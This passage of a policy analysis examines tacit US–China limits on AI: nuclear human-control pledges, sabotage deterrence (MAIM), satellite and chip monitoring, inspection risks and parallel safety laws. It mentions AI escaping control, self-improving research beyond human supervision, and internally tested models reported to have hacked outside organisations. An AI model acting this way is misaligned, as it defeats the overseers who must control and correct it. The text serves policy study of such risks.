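| No attacks on the other's data centres | For missiles, but not for hacking | A missile would, sabotage might not | Yes, if the victim hits back | High for a side that fears losing |
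| No open release of models that help make biological weapons | No, because help is a matter of degree | The release would, the danger might not | Yes | Higher for China |
| No fully automated AI research | Only at the extreme | Probably not quickly | Yes, if the AI escapes control | Very high |
| A ceiling on training compute | Yes, but the number is arbitrary | Partly | Only if more compute brings shared dangers | High |

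### Keeping humans in charge

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human being, not AI, should make any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) describes the statement as brief and non-binding. Like "no gas", the limit has few variants to argue over. It restrains little at present, because no leader is eager to hand that decision to a machine. The United States similarly gave up little by keeping nuclear bombs out of orbit. The limit could matter more if faster weapons shortened the time for a decision and officers began asking to automate the response.

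In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That limit is much broader and much vaguer. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the report was false. An analyst had produced it with a language model, and the military had prepared to intercept the ship. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, stresses that all this happened under direct human supervision. A rule requiring human involvement would therefore not have prevented the mistake. A stricter rule could require someone to check the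 AI's evidence first, but a foreign government could hardly tell whether anyone had done so.

### Data centres and dangerous releases

A missile strike on a data centre would be as conspicuous as an army crossing a border. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that governments currently treat training AI as normal and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable. In that sense the limit already exists, though perhaps only because neither government has yet had a strong reason to attack. Hacking is harder to classify, because a training run can fail through sabotage or an ordinary bug, and an intruder may only be spying.

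In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that both governments formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, but accepts that they trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. The promise would matter most, and be hardest to keep, when one government thought its rival was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, because keeping it might mean giving up the last chance to prevent that. Pre-emption remains an option in Washington, where a think-tank report, CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), urges American policymakers to rehearse how and when they might block a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence.

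Open weights pose a different problem because everyone can see when a developer releases a model for download, but the model's danger may not be apparent for some time. Whether a model "helps to make biological weapons" is also a matter of degree, since even a textbook helps a little. China Focus proposes testing models before release against benchmarks that both countries accept, but the two countries would have to negotiate those benchmarks.

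It would be hard to retaliate against a breach by doing the same. If a Chinese company released such a model, an American company that released another would only add to the danger, and nobody can recall weights that others have copied. The limit would also be a bigger sacrifice for China. Open models are central to its global AI strategy, whereas the leading American developers keep their best models closed, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). However, an engineered disease could spread to both countries no matter who released the model, so each has a reason to hold back its own developers even if the other does not.

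### Automated research

A ban on fully automated AI research would restrain far more. If AI systems could design their successors without human help, they might improve too fast for anyone to supervise. That could give their owner a decisive lead or let the systems escape the owner's control.

Despite the word "fully", this limit is less clear than "no gas", because companies hand research over to AI gradually. The Center for American Progress reports that one leading developer says the process has already begun. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of advanced AI, warns in *Refining MAIM* (2025) of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches a forbidden act in steps too small to count as a breach. China Focus would instead forbid any AI to modify itself without explicit human approval. That rule is clearer on paper, but a company could comply by having one employee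 approve whatever the system proposed.

The other obstacle to limiting automated research is that each government would have to give up what might be the fastest route to better AI while trusting that its rival had done the same inside closed laboratories. The nuclear promise is easy to keep because it requires so little. A limit on automated research could slow the race, so each government would be tempted to break it.

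### Why a compute ceiling makes a poor silent limit

Any ceiling on the compute used to train a model would be arbitrary, even though a number sounds more precise. Legislators who want to single out the most powerful models have chosen different powers of ten. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶. Rivals who could not talk would have no good reason to expect each other to pick either.

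Negotiators can also fail to agree on a number. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the difference between the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban could be summed up by the number of inspections allowed each year, which the two sides never agreed on.

The most obvious ceiling would be the current size of each side's largest training run. But that would preserve the leader's advantage, and each side would have to know the size of the other's largest run.

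Better algorithms also make any fixed ceiling on compute less restrictive over time. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer at the ceiling could build a model that would have taken eight times as much compute at the start. To keep ability constant, both governments would have to halve the ceiling every year, and without talking they would have to guess the right cut each time. Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, so a limit on that training alone would not cover those gains.

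AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 needed much less money and infrastructure than leading American models. DeepSeek's developers attributed this partly to better algorithms, and the release surprised senior American officials. If Washington had relied on counting chips, it might have underestimated DeepSeek.

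These weaknesses apply more to an unwritten ceiling than to compute limits in general. MIRI prefers limits on making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these activities more easily and would have more time to respond. Negotiators could choose a number, define what counts towards it and lower it as algorithms improved, all of which are hard to do by example.

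### Could threats of sabotage enforce a ceiling?

Threats might enforce a limit even if neither government trusts the other to keep it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang described "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers will not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

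In this argument, a government fears that a rival could dominate it through sole control of superintelligence, or destroy everyone by losing control of it. The government therefore prepares to sabotage any rival project that seems to be getting close. It might begin by secretly disrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. The rival expects this and does not start the project. If each can threaten the other in this way, both stay below the level of AI development that would provoke an attack, even if they have never written down where that level is.

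Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), both sides hold back because of threats, as they did with poison gas. But MAIM conflicts with a rule against attacking data centres, because each government must be ready to attack them.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives a personal estimate for each, assuming that the ones before it hold:

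- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
- China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months.

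#### When would a government strike?

As Wildeford and Delaney point out, an incoming nuclear missile is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence may include no event as clear as that. MIRI adds that a model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, and that even developers cannot predict how capable their next model will be.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a huge fleet of AIs designing their successors without human help would be a recognisable trigger. They say most projections have such a fleet taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to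 find out exactly how destructive it would have to be.

A company that automates a little more of its research may not realise that it is approaching a limit, whereas a state that blacks out another country knows that it has done something hostile. Vague threats may also deter an attack without deterring preparations for it, if American officials are right that the group Volt Typhoon has been preparing to sabotage American infrastructure.

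#### Could it find the project and stop it?

Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state could hide a project underground or spread it across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier AI now needs hardware worth billions of dollars, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to bury, and that protecting a project would slow it down. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, agree that such projects are probably visible and easy to sabotage today, but warn that both could change.

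Hendrycks and his co-authors also hoped that threats of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it could not detect without inspections.

Even successful sabotage might only delay a project, because developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached.

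In the earlier toy model, the more a government values a decisive lead, the more reliable its rival's sabotage must be to make holding back the better choice. Suppose a breach has a 50 per cent chance of bringing a decisive lead, and a government whose breach is thwarted faces an ordinary race. Sabotage must then stop about 63 per cent of otherwise successful breaches if the lead is worth 100, and about 97 per cent if it is worth 1,000.

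Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can be useful even if it fails to stop a determined rival. It can push the rival towards less risky methods, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions.

#### Would the threat start a war?

Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Even a smaller attack could bring massive retaliation. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Better defences against hacking might increase this danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike.

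Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself, and that governments would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. They are probably right. But to make the threats safer, they would have governments discuss triggers, agree on steps of escalation and allow inspections, and they acknowledge that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. The version most likely to be stable therefore depends on a good deal of explicit agreement. Under a purely tacit version, each government would have to guess what would provoke an attack.

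Mazarr would instead make AI projects and society harder to cripple, so that neither side felt it had to strike first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, which would give both countries time to adjust. If it arrived suddenly, resilience might not be enough.

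### A danger both governments share

Before the leaders' September 2026 summit, the Center for American Progress argued that talks should begin with loss of control, meaning AI that people can no longer direct or stop. It said cooperation on this required "mutual self-interest" rather than trust. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked outside organisations. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies later signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

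China's Communist Party has a selfish reason to care about dangerous AI, because an AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center for American Progress suspects that the party believes it can manage Chinese developers and worries more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, Beijing might accept some limits on Chinese companies in return for limits on American ones.

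The think tank proposed an emergency line, a working group on slowing development, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents. It also wanted the governments to define a "genuine security threat". Chinese state television had used that phrase in a post asking Washington to separate such threats from mere technological competition. The summit set up a channel but brought no commitment to slow down.

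A shared fear gives both governments a reason to hold back, but it does not establish where they should stop. Automated research is a security threat and also one of the main ways to win the technological competition, so Beijing's distinction does not settle whether to limit it. Bessent said on 8 September that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Evidence of Chinese restraint could remove that obstacle if it is the only one, but would change little if Washington mainly wants to keep its lead.

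Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping slowdown unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. China Books Review's *Before parity*, published the month before the leaders' May summit, doubted that the two countries could talk credibly about controlling AI until China's capabilities matched America's. In the meantime, it suggested extending the principle of human control to biological threats, not attacking civilian infrastructure, and keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and other non-state actors. It also proposed giving defenders time to prepare whenever a new model crossed a defined capability threshold, with China promising to do the same if it took the lead.

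These narrower limits fit the Cold War record better, since they mostly rule out things that neither government much wants to do. The leader would give up more by observing the waiting period, and the two sides would have to define the threshold. None of these limits would stop a company from automating its research in secret.

The United States could publish research on how to control AI even if China did not reciprocate. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might benefit from doing this alone, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their own models safer.

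## What can Washington and Beijing see of each other's AI work?

A tacit limit on AI would come without inspectors, so each government would have to detect the other's breaches by its own means. Several kinds of evidence could help:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Where large data centres are, how fast they grow and whether they are running | What the chips inside are doing |
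| Building permits, power and company records | Planned size, ownership and backup power | Changes of plan, and sites without public records |
| Chip sales and smuggling cases | Roughly how much compute a country has acquired | Undetected smuggling, and often who uses the chips |
| Published papers | Methods and research interests | Whatever a developer keeps secret |
| Tests of released models | The least that a developer could do when it built the model | Stronger models it has not released |
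| Hiring | Where scarce researchers have gone | What they are working on |
| Espionage | Potentially anything, including plans | Anything the spies happen not to reach |

### Counting fans from orbit

The heat that makes large data centres hard to hide also lets outsiders estimate their size. Epoch AI, a research organisation without access to secret intelligence, explains how it does this in its *Methodology*. Its analysts search satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much power the chips could be drawing. If they don't know which chips are inside, they infer the type from what the owner was buying at the time.

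At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. They estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI thinks that about 80 per cent of its estimates of power for computing are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It has also made larger mistakes, as when its analysts misidentified the cooling equipment at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

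The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows the construction of a campus in Inner Mongolia. It counts buildings as operating when images show coloured streaks from moving fans, water vapour above the cooling towers or cars parked outside. By August 2026 it put the campus's computing capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The first building at Horinger began operating 20 months after workers started clearing the land, so a rival watching by satellite would have had plenty of warning.

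Outsiders are much better at measuring a data centre they have found than at finding them all. On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. It now lists 96 sites, most of them in the United States. When it listed 86, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes this to the limits of open sources rather than to where companies are building. Many sites under 100 megawatts escape notice, and Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and presumably find more.

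Thermal images can help show whether a site is busy. The satellite company SatVu (2025) published one that showed activity in the cooling systems and substations of a data centre in Texas. But heat does not show what the computers are calculating, and this data centre belonged to a bitcoin-mining company.

### Smuggled chips

Another way to estimate a country's compute is to count the chips it acquires. Very few factories make the most advanced ones, so the legal trade is fairly easy to follow. Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute.

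Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, or about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. That implies China bought or made roughly 1.2 million. Even if that figure were exact, China's total could be between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. A government relying on a ceiling for total compute would have to accept an error of that size.

Trade records sometimes reveal part of the flow of AI hardware into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to their likely users, including universities. But identifying a chip's buyer does not reveal how the chip is used. ChinaTalk's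 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which would require suppliers to check who their customers are.

### What models, papers and people give away

American and Chinese researchers write more papers together than researchers from any other two countries (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Each side can therefore follow much of the other's academic work. Papers reveal less about companies' work, because companies have good reason to keep their most valuable methods secret.

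Testing a released model shows the minimum its developer could do when it built the model. The developer may have a better one that it keeps to itself or, like Anthropic with Mythos, shares with only a few users. A company may also release a smaller version that is cheaper to run, or add safeguards that hide some of what the model can do. Many models give better results when they run for longer, so a developer with plenty of chips can get more out of its own model than outside testers can.

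Open weights remove some of these obstacles, because testers can run the model for as long as they can afford and try to strip out its safeguards, but they still learn nothing about the developer's next model. A released model can also make its developer look stronger than it is. If Moonshot AI copied an American model to build Kimi K3, as the White House alleges, Kimi K3's performance overstates Moonshot's ability to make such advances itself.

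Hiring could expose a secret state project. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them without anyone noticing. Hiring will reveal less if AI systems take over much of the research.

Spies and hackers might see inside a laboratory, but a government cannot count on them. The United States discovered most of Iraq's biological weapons programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. The scale of the Soviet programme also came to light only through a defector. A government that publishes what its spies have found may also lose the source.

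Barnett and Scher note that deterrence by threat of sabotage needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists and other non-state actors, yet insecure enough for rival governments to see their progress. Tacit restraint has the same problem where it depends on espionage, because a company that protects its model from theft also makes it harder for Beijing to check that the United States is holding back.

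### What stays hidden

Even if each government knew exactly how many chips the other had, it would face a larger uncertainty about the other's algorithms. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 60,000 chips today, an equally capable model a year from now would need 20,000 at the slow rate and 1,000 at the fast one. These estimates describe the whole field, so a laboratory with a secret breakthrough could be even further ahead.

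Outsiders cannot easily tell what a data centre is running, because the same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or analyse intelligence. Sometimes they do not know who is using it either, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from others and often keep the details secret.

Using AI to speed up a laboratory's own research may be the hardest activity to detect, which would make a limit on it one of the hardest to enforce through monitoring. Training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that the finished model can run on a cluster of only a few. If that model could do AI research, it could improve algorithms rapidly without another large training run, and the laboratory might look the same from outside.

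### Why inspection can be dangerous

Governments could see more by giving each other access, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the transparency needed to expose cheating on an agreement may also reveal to a rival how to win an arms race or a war.

In their model, one state might secretly build weapons while another watches it. In each period, the secret effort has a probability λ of succeeding, which ends the agreement because the new weapons are plain to see. If it does not succeed, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let *D* be what the first state loses if the agreement ends, and *G* what it gains from having the weapons rather than being caught and punished. Leaving out the cost of the effort, the state has no reason to cheat when

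[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*D* ≥ λ*G*.

Suppose *G* is five times *D*. If the effort has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, the watching state must detect at least 44 per cent of unfinished efforts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must detect all of them. Faster progress therefore makes a limit much harder to enforce.

Inspectors can make cheating easier to detect, but they may also learn where the other side is weak. If they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. In that case, the inspected state foresees the danger and refuses access. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating without revealing too much about the inspected state's weaknesses.

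Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces, because battleships were easier to monitor from outside. They took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspections. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed them, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

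The consequences were worse in Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam's palaces and the offices of his security service. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman believe that the war would have been avoided if inspections had not endangered the regime, but that is less certain because Washington also wanted Saddam out of power.

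The danger of inspections also depends on their design. In the negotiations on the INF Treaty, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor at the exit that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect the country.

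Daley applies the argument to AI. To check the size of a training run, a monitor might ask how many chips a laboratory has, how they are connected and what they are computing. The answers could also reveal how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, which sites do military work and how the laboratory trains its models. Even a series of brief summaries might reveal when the laboratory runs experiments, and better AI tools would help a rival draw such conclusions from stored data. Daley thinks monitoring should prove compliance without revealing anything else, but considers it unproven that this would work against a hostile state.

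Tacit restraint avoids this danger because neither side has to admit inspectors. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, it can cover only activities that a rival can watch well enough from outside. That could plausibly include the construction of a giant data centre, but not a change in algorithms.

### Is AI too mixed up with everything else?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, sorted 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them:

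| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognise | Long-range missiles, with few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft, often limited without intrusive inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognise | Nuclear technology, limited with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons, with almost no agreements |

Inspectors have to look closely at a civilian nuclear reactor, but what they see there reveals little about a country's other forces. Some technologies need equally close inspection but are tied to many other secrets, which inspectors could expose. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control and expect AI to fall into it.

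Their argument is strongest against a ban on military AI. A limit on all very large data centres or training runs would not require anyone to distinguish military from civilian use, although it would also give up more civilian benefits. Daley places large computing clusters between missile silos and biotechnology, since they are big and visible but may serve both commercial and military users.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do rather than what they possess. Rivals would then look for the effects of an action, but could respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards might be tolerable for some cyberattacks, but it would be little use against an AI that had escaped control or given one country a decisive strategic advantage.

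### Who is easier to watch?

The United States probably reveals more about its data centres than China does. American local governments often publish permits, and companies advertise their projects. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Google maintains a public directory of its sites. Some information also gets out of China. A local government notice helped Epoch AI date one of the buildings at Horinger, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discussed the company's computing infrastructure in detail.

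Washington may have the advantage in learning about models, because Chinese developers are more willing than American ones to release the weights of their best models. It may therefore know more about Chinese companies' models than about the data centers that house them, while Beijing may know more about American data centers than about the models inside.

A Chinese state project might reveal much less than either country's companies do, since it would have no customers to attract and no need to release anything. It would still need chips, electricity and researchers. But finding no sign of such a project might not reassure Washington. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. They relied largely on presumption, reasoning that a country so good at concealment would leave little evidence. China could face the same suspicion even if it were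 holding back.

### What governments could stop being able to see

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, lists developments that could make AI work harder to restrain, several of which would also make it harder to observe. Smuggling and ordinary sales could spread chips across many small sites. Governments might stockpile chips in military data centres that they refuse to discuss. If more countries learned to make advanced chips, new chips would be harder to count. Better algorithms could make a giant campus unnecessary, and so could better methods of distributed training, which splits the training of one model between separate sites.

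Barnett considers most of these changes difficult or almost impossible to reverse, and warns that governments may not notice when they have gone too far. For instance, the developer of a dangerous model may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy, because the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

For now, the most ambitious projects are becoming easier to see. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Projects behind the frontier are more likely to become harder to see first, as smaller data centres become able to produce abilities that once required a giant one. In Gan's model of a pause, the time left to respond to a breach shrinks as compute grows. This is more worrying if governments also take longer to notice the breach.

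### Telling a rival where to look

Governments could also volunteer information. Barnett proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of their major AI data centres and updates on what their unreleased models can do.

Sharing the locations of data centres would be the easier first step. Satellites can find many of the largest sites anyway, so a list would reveal little about them, and the recipient could check it. If the recipient later found a large site missing from the list, it would have a specific reason for suspicion. The main objection is that the list could help a rival choose targets. Neither government is likely to include its secret military sites, which may be the ones its rival most wants to know about.

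Updates on unreleased models would fill a more important gap, but a rival could not easily check the updates. They would also show how close the race was. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can cause a team with a narrow lead to take fewer precautions.

Governments can also agree on what an observer may collect. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory using standard sensors. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country may inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. A similar agreement for data centres might allow cameras to record construction and cooling equipment but nothing inside the buildings. That would help verify a limit on the size of the data centres, but not on the algorithms they run.

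## Do similar AI safety rules in both countries amount to coordination?

By late 2026 the United States and China both had rules meant to make advanced AI safer, and some of the rules were similar. Each country can read the other's laws, though it may struggle to see inside the other's AI laboratories. The similar rules are a form of tacit restraint if each country keeps its own partly because the other does, but if each would have them anyway, they show only that the two countries worry about similar things.

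### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government would reduce the risks of its own country's AI because it believes its own security requires this, whatever the other does. Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now.

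The two governments would still talk, partly to get better at AI safety. They could compare ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. American researchers have worked on such problems for longer, while Chinese officials know more about running AI regulation. Some exchanges would also help the rival build more capable models, but Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable.

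Talking would also show each side what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will tend to assume it takes none, which gives them a reason to cut their own. Sheehan does not expect trust to solve this, since Americans cannot simply believe Chinese officials who say they take a risk "very seriously". But a detailed conversation often reveals whether the officials have thought hard about the risk. Americans would then have more confidence in the officials' understanding, but tacit restraint also requires confidence in their intentions, because a government can understand a danger thoroughly and still accept it in order to win.

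Sheehan warns against loosening American chip controls in return for more Chinese work on safety. He argues that safety is complex and keeps changing, so a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. If a trade is all Beijing wants, he thinks the United States should walk away. His argument is persuasive for research, which takes sustained effort, but less so for a simple limit, which a government can keep for purely selfish reasons. Both superpowers did so when they stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

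He also admits that safety in parallel might not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

### What the rules require

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI, so its binding rules come mainly from the states. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises three of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), is the first state law to require yearly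 independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

SB 53 targets catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally.

US federal policy relies on companies' cooperation. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company promises to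 monitor its models during training and use, especially for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor is to assess it independently, and a board committee is to oversee the whole arrangement.

The accord originally had no timetable. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to form the internal teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

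Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it came with no means of enforcement, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that companies remain free to decide how far their own oversight extends. This objection applies to the outside audits too, because an auditor can truthfully report that a company's controls work as intended even if the company designed them to do very little.

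China began regulating earlier. Sheehan describes its rules, built up over four years, as the most extensive and detailed in the world. The main regulation on generative AI dates from 2023 and covers only services offered to the public. It requires providers to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content. Regulators have added strict rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and have begun developing safeguards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

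China addresses catastrophic AI risks mostly in non-binding documents. The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses the use of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed industry commitments to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Officials have also produced nearly 200 key technical standards, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

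China still has no comprehensive AI law. Caixin (2026) reported that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning agency, promised to speed up work on one and to set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI.

| | US state laws | White House Accord | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developers publish how they assess risks | Companies monitor their own models; a separate order offers voluntary federal review | Compulsory security assessment for public services |
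| Incident reports | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Not among the four layers | Providers report illegal content; general cybersecurity rules cover other incidents |
| Outside audit | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Review by state regulators |
| Penalties | Fines, up to $1 million for a first violation in New York | None | Warnings, or suspension of the service |
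| Catastrophic risk | The main concern | Hacking, biological and chemical threats | Mostly in non-binding documents |

The closest match is between the White House Accord and the Chinese companies' commitments, which are both voluntary and call for internal safety teams. The binding rules have less in common. Chinese regulators have more power to keep a product off the market, but they have used it mainly to control information and protect users. The American states focus more on catastrophes but let developers decide whether to release a model.

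### A test for coordination

To tell coordination from coincidence, it helps to ask whether a country would have adopted its rule if the other had none, and whether it would drop the rule if the other dropped its own.

| | It would keep the rule if its rival repealed its own | It would drop the rule too |
|---|---|---|
| It would have adopted the rule anyway | Parallel self-interest | Self-interest that has come to depend on the rival |
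| It adopted the rule because of its rival | Learning or imitation | Reciprocity |

The more important question is whether a country would repeal its rule if its rival repealed its own. A country that copies a good idea and would keep it whatever its rival did has learned from the rival, but it is not holding back in the expectation that the rival will too.

The answers depend largely on how much a rule costs in the race. Suppose a safety rule is worth 4 to each country in accidents avoided at home and costs 1 in paperwork and delay. If only one country has the rule, it also loses ground worth *h*, which its rival gains. The payoffs are then:

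| | B has the rule | B has no rule |
|---|---|---|
| A has the rule | 3, 3 | 3 − *h*, *h* |
| A has no rule | *h*, 3 − *h* | 0, 0 |

If *h* is 2, each country does better with the rule whatever its rival does, so they will have similar rules without any coordination. If *h* is 5, each does better without the rule whatever its rival does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The rule can then survive only through reciprocity. With permanent retaliation after a breach, a government will keep it if

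δ ≥ (*h* − 3)/*h*,

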